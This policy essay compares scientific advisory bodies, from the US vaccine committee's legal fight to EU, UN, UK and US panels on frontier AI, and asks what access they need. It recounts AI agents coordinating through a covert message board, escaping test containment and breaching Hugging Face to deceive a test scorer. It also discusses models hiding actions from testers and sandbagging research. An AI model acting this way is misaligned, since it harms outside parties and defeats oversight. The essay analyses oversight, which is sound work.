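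The old committee's record does not fit the "rubber stamp" label very well. When it considered extending the human papillomavirus vaccine to adults aged 27 to 45, it found that the benefits varied and the costs were high, so it left the choice to patients and their doctors. In April 2025 most members of its Covid-19 working group also favoured narrower recommendations for the Covid-19 vaccine.

The health department's other reason was more practical. The previous administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, and the department said President Trump could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028. Fixed terms are meant to prevent a new government from changing a whole panel at once, but they also let an outgoing government fill a panel for most of its successor's term. The department therefore had a fair objection to the timing of these terms.

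### How the committee's work changed

Groups made up of committee members, CDC staff and representatives of medical societies studied the research and drafted recommendations for the old committee. They used a standard set of questions about a vaccine's benefits, harms, costs and acceptability to patients. Kennedy removed the medical societies from these groups, calling them special interests.

Critics said the new committee also received poorer evidence. Your Local Epidemiologist (2026), in *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, complained that speakers often presented evidence selectively and that CDC scientists were not allowed to present their own data. The newsletter supported the legal challenge to the committee, so it was not neutral. But one example is public. In June 2025, the committee discussed thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. CDC staff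 had written a briefing that found no evidence linking it to autism. Officials removed the briefing from the meeting's website, and a former leader of an anti-vaccine group presented the case against thimerosal.

The new members voted in June to stop using flu vaccines that contain thimerosal, which few American doses still contained. In September they advised that Covid-19 vaccination should be an individual decision. They also advised against the combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox in children under four, and postponed a decision on hepatitis B (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*). The hand-picked committee split 8 to 3 in December when it passed the hepatitis B measure, which the Vaccine Integrity Project had tried to prevent.

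Kennedy's department soon bypassed the new committee as well. On 5 January 2026 the CDC's acting director cut the agency's list of routinely recommended childhood vaccines from 17 to 11. He acted on the advice of three officials who ran other health agencies, after Trump had asked for a schedule closer to those of other rich countries. Government lawyers later told a court that the United States had been an outlier and that ACIP was purely advisory.

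### What the courts decided

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026, a federal judge in Boston ruled that they were likely to win on two main points: the CDC could not change the childhood schedule without a prior recommendation from ACIP, and the new committee was probably not "fairly balanced", as the 1972 law requires (Murphy, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*).

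The committee's charter calls for expertise in vaccines or immunisation, but Judge Murphy found that only 6 of the 15 members seemed to have meaningful experience of vaccines, even after giving two recent appointees the benefit of the doubt. Selecting members had historically taken about two years, with a public call for candidates and letters of recommendation, but Kennedy's department chose the first group in less than four months. Murphy suspended 13 appointments, the committee's votes and the new childhood schedule until the court could decide the full case.

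Retsef Levi, one of the suspended members, said he was puzzled that a judge felt able to evaluate their qualifications, according to tdefender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* (2026). He had a point, because courts usually leave scientific judgements to agencies. But Murphy was applying criteria the government had written, and its lawyers had given him little more than the short biographies on the committee's website. Siri, who disagreed with the ruling, blamed the lawyers for not submitting the members' full records. Murphy acknowledged that better evidence might change his view.

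The ruling did not reinstate the 17 former members. The 1972 law regulates a committee's balance but does not protect its members from dismissal. A health secretary could therefore dismiss a whole panel again and, if he took more care over the process, appoint qualified people who mostly shared his opinions.

Murphy also suspended the votes without deciding whether they were scientifically sound. Courts are better at judging procedure than scientific claims about hepatitis B, so a government that follows the right procedure could still adopt a mistaken recommendation.

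### A committee that cannot meet

The government appealed at the end of April, but only against the suspension of the appointments. On 6 October its lawyer asked a federal appeals court in Boston to lift that part of the order. According to Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, he said the committee could not meet because a court might block any new members too. Experts cited in UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked* replied that nothing prevented Kennedy from appointing members by the proper procedure. Even Siri asked why the department had not done so.

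The CDC asked for nominations on 30 October. In mid-November 2026 the appeal was still pending, and the committee had not met since December 2025. Its next meeting was due in late February 2027 (Jaxen, 2026, *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*).

The delay affects new products most. In August the FDA approved a Moderna flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over. Because the committee has not recommended it, private insurers do not have to cover it, and some patients have paid for it themselves, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* (2026). Recommendations from before June 2025 still stand, so most routine vaccines remain free.

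Murphy's ruling protected the committee's role by requiring the CDC to consult it. But that requirement can also help a government that wants fewer recommendations, because nobody can make new ones while the committee's seats are empty. Meanwhile, officials can keep planning without the committee. In August, Trump ordered a task force of senior officials, led by the director of the National Institutes of Health, to write new proposals on childhood vaccines. Mint's *Trump Officials to Miss His Vaccine Recommendation Deadline* reported in November that the department had sent a draft to the White House.

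### What advisers need besides access

Committee members need fixed terms and protection from dismissal except for a stated cause, such as an undeclared conflict of interest. Their terms should be staggered. On a committee of 17 with evenly staggered four-year terms, about four seats would fall vacant each year, and a new government could appoint a majority after a little over two years. Voters would eventually get a say in who the advisers are, but a minister could not replace the whole committee because of one report. Members should also stay until their successors take office, so that a minister cannot silence the committee by leaving seats empty.

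Advisers may have access but lack the staff and time to use it. Nine advisers who each give 20 days a year supply 180 working days, which is less than one full-time employee. They cannot search an organisation as large as NASA for overlooked dangers without staff of their own. Permanent staff also remember earlier advice. Primack and von Hippel described how officials had forgotten a panel's advice by the time they chose the supersonic airliner's engines. The temporary committees had moved on before the problem was resolved.

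Even with access, advisers must be free to publish their conclusions in time and to correct a minister who misdescribes them. This freedom does little without secure tenure, because a president can wait for the controversy to pass and then abolish the panel, as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) found.

The official who makes the decision should have to reply in writing to a serious warning before acting on the policy, as the energy secretary must when the nuclear safety board makes a formal recommendation. The warning also has to be specific. Under such a rule, NASA could have answered Blomberg's general concern by promising to look for more money. But if the panel had asked why the shuttle could fly again before engineers had explained the lost foam, a named manager would have had to give a reason or delay the launch.

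## What can today's AI advisory panels see?

In early 2020, most of the figures that Britain's epidemic modellers wanted were either held by public bodies or had never been collected. Private companies hold most of the equivalent data on advanced AI. The few firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI, have the results of their own safety tests, records of what their models did during those tests, and new models that nobody outside can try yet. A minister cannot pass any of this to an advisory panel if the government doesn't have it.

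Governments can also lack information about AI. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped from test environments and entered other organisations' systems. But in November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A right to see a company's records would not help with an incident the company had never noticed.

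Some European governments also doubt that they could check a company's account even if they had it. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reported that Finland and Estonia wrote that Europe needs to be able to evaluate the most advanced models independently. Hungary proposed a team of independent evaluators who would have security clearance before an incident occurred.

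### The European Union's scientific panel

The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities, and to alert the office to serious risks from general-purpose models. The European Commission appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most of them work in universities, and the rest come from public bodies, independent research and civil society. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher on AI risk.

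In July 2025 the Commission had to wait another year before it could investigate or fine AI companies, and it planned to rely on the panel's alerts until then, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*. But the panel started late and existed for only the last two months of that wait, which ended when the Commission gained its new powers on 2 August 2026.

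The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members from working for an AI provider, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, and makes their declarations of interest public. Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. It can dismiss a member who breaks the rules on independence or confidentiality, but the regulation does not list unwelcome advice as a ground for dismissal. This is better protection than the American vaccine committee had. However, all 60 terms end in the summer of 2028, when the Commission could replace the whole panel without dismissing anyone.

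### How the panel asks for a company's information

The panel cannot demand anything from a company itself. It has to ask the AI Office, in several steps:

1. The Commission consults the panel's chair and appoints a member as rapporteur, the person who leads a particular task. It can add two contributors.
2. The rapporteur writes a request explaining why the task is impossible without the information. The request must ask for no more than the task needs.
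3. At least a third of the panel, which is 20 members, must authorise the request.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking account of trade secrets. The two weeks start only when the request is complete, and the office can ask for further details first.
5. If the office agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which then sends a formal request to the company. If the office refuses, it must tell the panel why.
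6. Before seeing the answer, the rapporteur promises to use it only for the stated purpose and explains how it will stay confidential. The office can still withhold it if it foresees a security risk.
7. The rapporteur and the two contributors may then read the material for a limited time.

A formal request from the Commission puts some pressure on a company to answer fully and accurately. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the request must set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model. So a panel whose request the Commission takes up gets better evidence than it could by writing to the company directly.

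The difficulty is getting a request approved. The American nuclear safety board is entitled to whatever it "considers necessary", whereas the AI Office decides what the European panel needs. The panel advises the AI Office, so the Office has to rule on requests that might expose its own mistakes. It must regularly tell the AI Board, which represents the member states, what requests it has received and what it decided. These reports are a little like the nuclear board's reports to Congress on refusals, but the regulation does not say that the AI Office's reports will be public.

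The Commission also controls who can request information. Members may start work on an alert or another task on their own initiative, but only a rapporteur can request information, and the regulation says the Commission "may" appoint one. If it did not, no one working on the task could make a request. There is no sign that the Commission has used the rule to block requests. Members are also paid only for tasks that the AI Office has asked for, so they would not be paid for investigating a danger it had overlooked.

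The procedure covers what companies hold, but the AI Office also has useful files, including the incident reports that Virkkunen mentioned and safety documents from companies that follow a voluntary code of practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code and Meta has not. The regulation gives the panel no right to any of these files. Officials may share them, as British officials sometimes shared hospital figures, but they can choose which ones.

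Lawyers also contest the AI Act's reach, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Act mainly regulates models that companies have put on the market, but the agents that escaped in 2026 were still being tested. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies to them. Virkkunen maintains that the Act is sufficient. If it doesn't cover models in testing, the panel could obtain documents about the models people already use but be refused those about a company's newest ones, because its requests depend on the Commission's powers.

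### How the panel sends an alert

A qualified alert is a formal warning from the panel to the AI Office about a general-purpose model. The panel can send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for the company. The Act presumes that a model meets these conditions if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Outsiders can only estimate the number of calculations unless the company publishes it.

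An alert needs the approval of a simple majority of the panel, which is 31 votes. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act. It can ask the company for information, evaluate the model, or require the company to reduce the risk. In a serious case, the Commission can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. If the office decides not to act, it must close the alert.

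The rules on confidential information fit badly with this vote. Suppose a rapporteur obtains a company's test records and finds that a model can disable the software that monitors it. At most three members have read the records, so at least 28 of the 31 votes needed for an alert must come from members relying on their colleagues' judgement. The regulation does not specify how much the three may tell the others. A cautious member might abstain, which has the same effect as voting against because an alert needs a majority of all the members.

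The panel can send an alert without first obtaining confidential records. It needs only a reason to suspect a risk, which it could find in published research, a company's own safety report or a test that outsiders can repeat. It could then leave the investigation to the AI Office, which has much stronger powers. Sending the alert first is probably better in an emergency, because the process could easily take ten weeks if the panel sought records first: two for the AI Office to consider the request, perhaps four for the company to answer, two for the panel to write and vote on the alert, and two more for the office to decide. The Commission's own enquiries have been no faster. It sent its first formal questions to AI companies about safety on 29 August 2026, and the AI Office was still analysing the answers in early November.

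The Commission can now investigate companies without an alert from the panel, so the main effect of an alert is to make the AI Office decide by a deadline. Vallance and Whitty's email about the three-tier system could not make ministers do the same. But the European Commission's regulation only requires the office to give the panel reasons when it refuses a request for documents. It doesn't have to explain its decision on an alert, even when it closes one about a dangerous model.

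If the AI Office closed an alert without giving its reasons, the panel could not tell why. The Office might have seen evidence that the risk was small, or it might accept that the risk was real but think that withdrawing the model would do more harm. It might also be worried about a trade dispute. Soares reported that after the EU announced a fine of €890 million for Google under another law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

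If the AI Office does act on an alert, officials must appoint a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise on the measures. Those three would presumably have to know which measures the Commission was considering, and they could object to a weak one before it was final, a right the rest of the panel doesn't have.

### What members may say in public

Members may not reveal confidential information they learn through the panel, and the Commission can dismiss those who do. Members may still discuss published evidence, as Garwin did when he testified against the supersonic airliner.

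The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations without undue delay. It can leave out trade secrets, confidential business information and anything that would harm the "strategic interests of the Union". That last exception is vague enough to cover advice that embarrasses the Commission. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre run the secretariat, so officials decide when the exception applies.

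The regulation does not list alerts among the documents that the secretariat must publish, though an alert might count as an opinion or recommendation. If it does not, the AI Office could close an alert without the European Parliament or the public knowing that the panel had sent it.

Members can also create a public record through hearings. If three of them request a hearing, the chair may have the secretariat organise it, and the secretariat must publish the list of participants and the conclusions. A company could refuse to attend, but its refusal would at least be visible.

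### The panel's first six months

Virkkunen met the panel in a special session on 9 October 2026, according to the European Commission. They discussed incidents in which companies had lost control of models, how well people can still monitor what models are doing, and the prospect of AI systems that improve themselves.

The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that the panel then helped to write questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. ECO reported that the AI Office sent the two companies further questions on 6 November, asking about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their safety practices. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a weak source, cites a Euronews report that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures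 insufficient.

This is the clearest sign so far that the panel has had any influence. Its members helped decide what the Commission would ask, whereas SAGE's modellers seldom managed to shape the questions they received. But the regulation guarantees the panel access only to information that the Commission collects at the panel's request. The November questions were the AI Office's own, and the Commission has not said whether the panel will see the answers. If the panel doesn't see them, its members won't know whether the companies properly answered the questionnaire they helped with.

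On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time. The AI Office told members about its first enforcement actions and the subjects on which it wanted scientific advice, and invited them to suggest other subjects. Members spent the afternoon working out the scope of their first projects, on subjects such as cyber risk, biological weapons and loss of control. So within six months the panel had some access to the Commission's aims and a chance to influence them. But it is not clear that members received a list of the actions under consideration as well as the account of those already taken.

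The panel's chair had also briefed the AI Board five days earlier, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*. This gives the panel a route to national governments that does not depend entirely on the AI Office. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist on the panel, could be another link. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reported his appointment as Lead Scientific Adviser. He might be able to explain officials' thinking to the other experts, as Angela McLean did for Britain's modellers, but if he works closely with officials, he may also find it harder to criticise them.

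By late November the Commission had not announced any qualified alert. This is weak evidence that the panel had not sent one, because the Commission may not have to announce alerts. Even if the panel had sent none, that would not show it had looked and found no problems, because it was still planning its first work.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members come from every region of the world and serve in a personal capacity. Their main task is to bring together existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. They present an annual report at a UN meeting on AI governance, and the report is meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Their mandate excludes military uses of AI.

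The founding resolution gives the panel no power to demand information from a company or a government. The panel can invite people to talk to it, but they can decline. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, so it seems unlikely to press those companies to help. In this respect the panel resembles SAGO, the WHO group that asked China for data on the origins of Covid-19 and never received them.

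The UN panel also isn't part of any one government's decision-making, so no minister has to tell it what they are considering or why they ignored its last report. It can warn that safeguards in general are inadequate, but it usually won't know that a particular regulator is about to approve a particular model.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can speak quickly and in public. It published its first thematic brief about two months after the event it covers, in which OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) states that the brief separates what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

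### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report began with an agreement between governments at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. About 30 countries, along with the EU, the UN and the OECD, nominated members of a panel to advise on its contents.

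The report reviews the scientific evidence and does not recommend particular policies. Its writers work mainly from published research and the documents that companies choose to release. Companies have also been able to comment on drafts. The first edition acknowledged the weakness of this arrangement, noting that AI companies often share little about their models, especially before release, for commercial and safety reasons.

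A review of published evidence can still correct a factual mistake. If a minister claimed that nobody had observed a model deceiving its testers, an official could look up the experiments in the report. But the report appears about once a year, with occasional shorter updates, and companies release new models far more often. Governments also don't have to reply to the report.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

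The British government has sought access to the models themselves. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, employs scientists and engineers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities and try to defeat their safeguards. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is not an outside adviser, though its scientists may be as independent-minded as those on a panel.

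The institute has no statutory power to demand a model, so it tests models by agreement. In 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In 2025 OpenAI said it had given the institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, and versions of models that would answer requests the public versions refuse. Access to these less restricted versions helps testers distinguish what a model can do from what its safeguards stop it doing. Testers who see only the public version might mistake a trained refusal to answer questions about weapons for a lack of knowledge.

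A company can offer less access next time, or give the institute a few days when it needs several weeks. The institute may then have to choose between complaining publicly and keeping the company's goodwill. The presidential advisers who kept quiet to preserve their influence were in a similar position, though they risked alienating a president rather than a company.

An outside panel would get data from the institute, as the epidemic modellers did from Public Health England. If the British government convened SAGE over a dangerous model, SAGE could ask the institute for its test results, but the institute might have promised the company to keep some of them confidential. The scientists would then have to advise from a summary.

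### American advisers and the White House accord

The most prominent science panel in Washington is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a successor to the committee that Nixon abolished. Trump re-established it by executive order in January 2025. The order requires federal agencies to give the council scientific and technical information when its co-chairs request it, as far as the law allows. The order does not give the council a right to companies' information, and the president does not have to respond to the council's advice.

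In March 2026, Trump filled much of the council with business leaders, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI. Zuckerberg could not sit on the EU's panel because he works for a provider of AI models. He has access to data that the panel's members lack, but only about his own company, and he has an obvious interest in which data the president hears about. Such a council may know a great deal about AI and still be a poor check on a policy that benefits its members' firms.

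Congress separately provided for a National AI Advisory Committee in a 2020 law. It is unclear how large a role the committee plays in late 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. Like the British institute, it is part of the government.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

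An external auditor could see far more than an advisory panel if a company let it examine unreleased models and the records of failed tests. The value of this to the government would depend on several things that are still unclear:

- who chooses the auditor, and whether the company can replace one that is too critical
- whether the auditor sees models that the company uses only internally
- whether its findings go to the government, or only to the company's board

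If only the board sees the findings, officials and their scientific advisers will know that an audit took place but not what it found.

Two weeks after the signing, about 400 scientists from 34 countries wrote that voluntary commitments were not enough. They proposed an international body to set standards for containing models during tests and to keep a register of serious incidents, which would eventually become public. A register would supply some of the overall picture that Virkkunen said the Commission lacked, if companies noticed and reported their incidents.

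### How the bodies compare

| Body | Data | Options | Reasons | Publication | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Partial: company information if the AI Office and the Commission agree | Partial: briefings from officials, and three members advise on measures that follow an alert | Partial: for refused information requests, but not for closed alerts | Opinions, with exceptions; unclear for alerts | Partial: a decision on each alert within two weeks, with no public reply |
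| UN panel | Published research and whatever others volunteer | None | None | Yes | None |
| International AI Safety Report | Published research and whatever companies release | None | None | Yes | None |
| UK AI Security Institute (part of government) | Models and safeguards, as far as each company agrees | Unknown | Unknown | Some results | None known |
| PCAST (United States) | Federal information on request; no right to companies' information | Unknown | Unknown | Partial: federal law generally requires open meetings | None |
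| Auditors under the White House accord | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None known |

The EU's panel has the strongest formal position of the outside bodies, and it is the only one whose warnings a regulator must deal with by a deadline. The British institute probably sees more of the models than any of the panels do. No organisation yet combines that formal position with that much access to the models.

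Some experts belong to more than one of these bodies. Bengio sits on the EU's panel, co-chairs the UN's and chairs the International AI Safety Report. This overlap helps published findings spread quickly between the bodies, but he cannot share confidential ones. Suppose an expert on both the EU and UN panels, while working for the EU, read in a company's records that a model had hidden its actions from its testers, and a UN draft stated that it never had. The expert would know that the draft was wrong but could not explain why.

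## What access would a panel on frontier AI risk need?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym, and they broke in to help them cheat on it. OpenAI later published a dated account of what its staff had noticed. Those dates make it possible to work out what an outside panel would have learned from different kinds of access, and whether it would have learned it in time.

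### Who knew what, and when

The first signs came about two months before the attack. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that was meant only to supply them with software. By 26 May, some of them had used the server to reach the internet without permission. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the server as a message board and also saw forbidden internet use.

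On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and to agents using the server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic brought the server down. The next day, staff found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledged that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand that the message board existed or why it mattered, although the company's responders had found it nine days earlier.

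Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems, which ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know who was behind it but had already told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI then got in touch to ask whether it was one of the victims, as Willison (2026) pointed out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). It is not clear when OpenAI first told a government.

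The table estimates what a panel would have known on each date with one of four kinds of access.

| Date | Public information | Incident reports from the company | Records of tests and training | A representative inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Nothing | Probably nothing | Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | What one team had seen, if it told them |
| 27 June | Nothing | Probably nothing, because staff let the test continue | Agents working together during a hacking test | The alert, and the advice not to stop |
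| 5 July | Nothing | Perhaps a breach of an internal server | Agents had caused the breach | The plan to resume testing on 7 July |
| 13 July | Nothing | Nothing from OpenAI, which had not noticed | Most of the attack | Nothing, unless they were reading the records |
| 16 July | An unidentified AI agent had attacked Hugging Face | Some further detail from Hugging Face | Enough to identify the attacker | Enough to identify the attacker, if they searched the records |
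| 20 July | No more than on 16 July | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible | Confirmation from the agents' files | The link between the two investigations |

A panel that relied on public information would have learned of the danger after the attack was over, and even then it would have learned little. By 24 July, neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

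Incident reports would have helped only once somebody at OpenAI recognised an incident. The events of 5 July, six days before the attack, might have counted as one, but leaders who did not know about the message board would have reported a damaged server. Early reports also change. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face first disclosed access to limited internal data, then added findings about customers' content on 27 July, and on 30 July corrected its account of which outside organisations were involved.

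The agents' records contained the warning signs from the start. OpenAI has since expanded a system that reads agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI is judging its own product with hindsight, but its claim fits the other evidence that the records existed and nobody had combined them.

On 27 June, 14 days before the attack began, a representative inside the company could have asked why agents that were supposed to be isolated were communicating with one another. But OpenAI's own staff had the same facts and let the test run. The representative's only advantage would have been a different job, with no test results to deliver and someone outside the company to call. That contact would also have had to act quickly. If a regulator had taken two weeks to decide how to respond to the warning,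 as the EU's AI Office may, its decision would have been due on 11 July, the day the attack began.

### What METR was allowed to see

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. METR published the resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on 26 August.

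They read about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data, but they could not search the company's systems themselves or experiment with the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers' access to that model.

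OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, covering matters such as which models had taken part, what instructions they had received and whether they had tried to conceal what they did. Several other subjects were out of scope:

- the agents' behaviour in training since May
- their attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- how well the company's safeguards and its later investigation had worked
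- whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, and how it had arisen.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also noted the narrow range of dates. METR could explain how the agents had behaved, so far as those dates allowed, but could not judge whether OpenAI should have acted in May or June. A panel checking the company's decisions would want to start with that question.

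Even this limited access changed the account of the attack. OpenAI described the agents as trying to find or steal the answers to their test. METR concluded from the transcripts that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many of them had impossible tasks, because the designers of ExploitGym had unintentionally included targets that nobody could break into in the required way. Within hours, these agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers. But they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for a way to deceive it. If METR is right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have removed the motive for the attack, but removing the impossible tasks might have.

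### What the UN panel added

The UN's scientific panel on AI has no right to companies' records. Its brief of 21 September gave the same figures as METR for the number of agents and messages, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. So the panel could assess an incident without special access, but it did so 70 days after the attack and depended on someone else having had inside access.

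The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI contributed mainly by disputing how unusual the incident was. OpenAI called it an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, replied in effect that researchers had seen AI systems pursue unwanted goals before, so the incident raised serious questions about how companies train agents. The panel found that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

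Published evidence supported Bengio. METR had recently documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But neither Bengio nor OpenAI could show outsiders how often this behaviour occurs. That would require searching the companies' training records, and METR's agreement with OpenAI had excluded the question.

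According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the brief also listed failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and the response to alerts. A panel could test a model for months without learning about any of these, because they all concern how the company operates. The UN panel concluded more generally that governments now have to deal with agents and the environments they operate in, as well as models.

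### Data, options and reasons in an AI company

A panel on frontier AI would need access to test results, incident logs, unreleased models and records of how the company uses its models internally. Without the last two, a panel with a right to examine every model shortly before release would still have missed the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI never meant to release that model, and only a small number of its staff used it, CyberScoop reported. A panel that saw only test results would also have missed the first warnings, because the agents began leaving messages during training.

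An incident log might have been more useful here than access to an unreleased model. Separate groups of staff dealt with the message board in May, the alert in June and the damaged server in July. Someone who read the three entries together would have had a fair chance of connecting them.

The options that matter are often those open to the company. On 6 July OpenAI resumed the tests with the server repaired. It could instead have resumed them with someone reading the agents' messages, or waited until it understood how the agents had taken control. Governments have their own options, such as delaying a release, requiring stronger safeguards or ordering a company to report what it knows. A panel that advised only on releases would not have advised on the most important decision in this case, which was whether to restart a test.

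The panel would also need the reasons for decisions. OpenAI's account of 27 June records the advice to let the test continue but does not explain it. Perhaps the staff on call thought the agents could not get out, and a panel could have asked for proof. Perhaps they thought strange network traffic was normal during a hacking test, in which case it would have been worth comparing the traffic with that of earlier tests. Or they may have understood the danger and decided that the results were worth the risk.

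The third possibility would be a deliberate trade-off. When ministers make one, advisers have good reason to hold back, because voters can remove ministers. Nobody elected OpenAI's on-call staff, and part of the risk they were taking fell on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to it. The democratic objection to advisers checking ministers is therefore a weak reason for a panel not to check a company. The objection still applies to the government that regulates the company, so a panel should separate fact from preference more carefully when it criticises a regulator.

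### How deep the access has to go

The simplest way to examine a model is to use it as a customer would, but this can miss a lot. OpenAI's report describes tests, run after the incident, of how often a model attacked the surrounding computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

Suppose the bare model misbehaves in one run out of 100 and the public version in one out of 10,000. An evaluator who watches 300 runs of the bare model has a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. With 300 runs of the public version, the chance is 3 per cent. A report based on the public version would be accurate about the product customers use, but would give almost no warning about the model the company was running in its laboratory.

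Two experiments from 2025 tested depth of access more directly. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues, describes how Anthropic researchers trained a model with the secret aim of exploiting flaws in the systems that score models' answers during training. Four teams then tried to discover the aim. The three that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. The experiment was small and the secret was artificial. The training data also included documents about the flaws, a more generous clue than an investigator would usually get.

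The second experiment is less encouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor and colleagues had one team train some models to hide their abilities and another team try to identify those models. The second team could not do so reliably, even when it could look inside the models. It was better at recovering the hidden abilities. A little further training, with a single correct example of the task, consistently brought them out, though it also improved some of the honest models. A panel that wants to know what a model can do may therefore need permission to retrain a copy, which is much more than companies usually allow outsiders.

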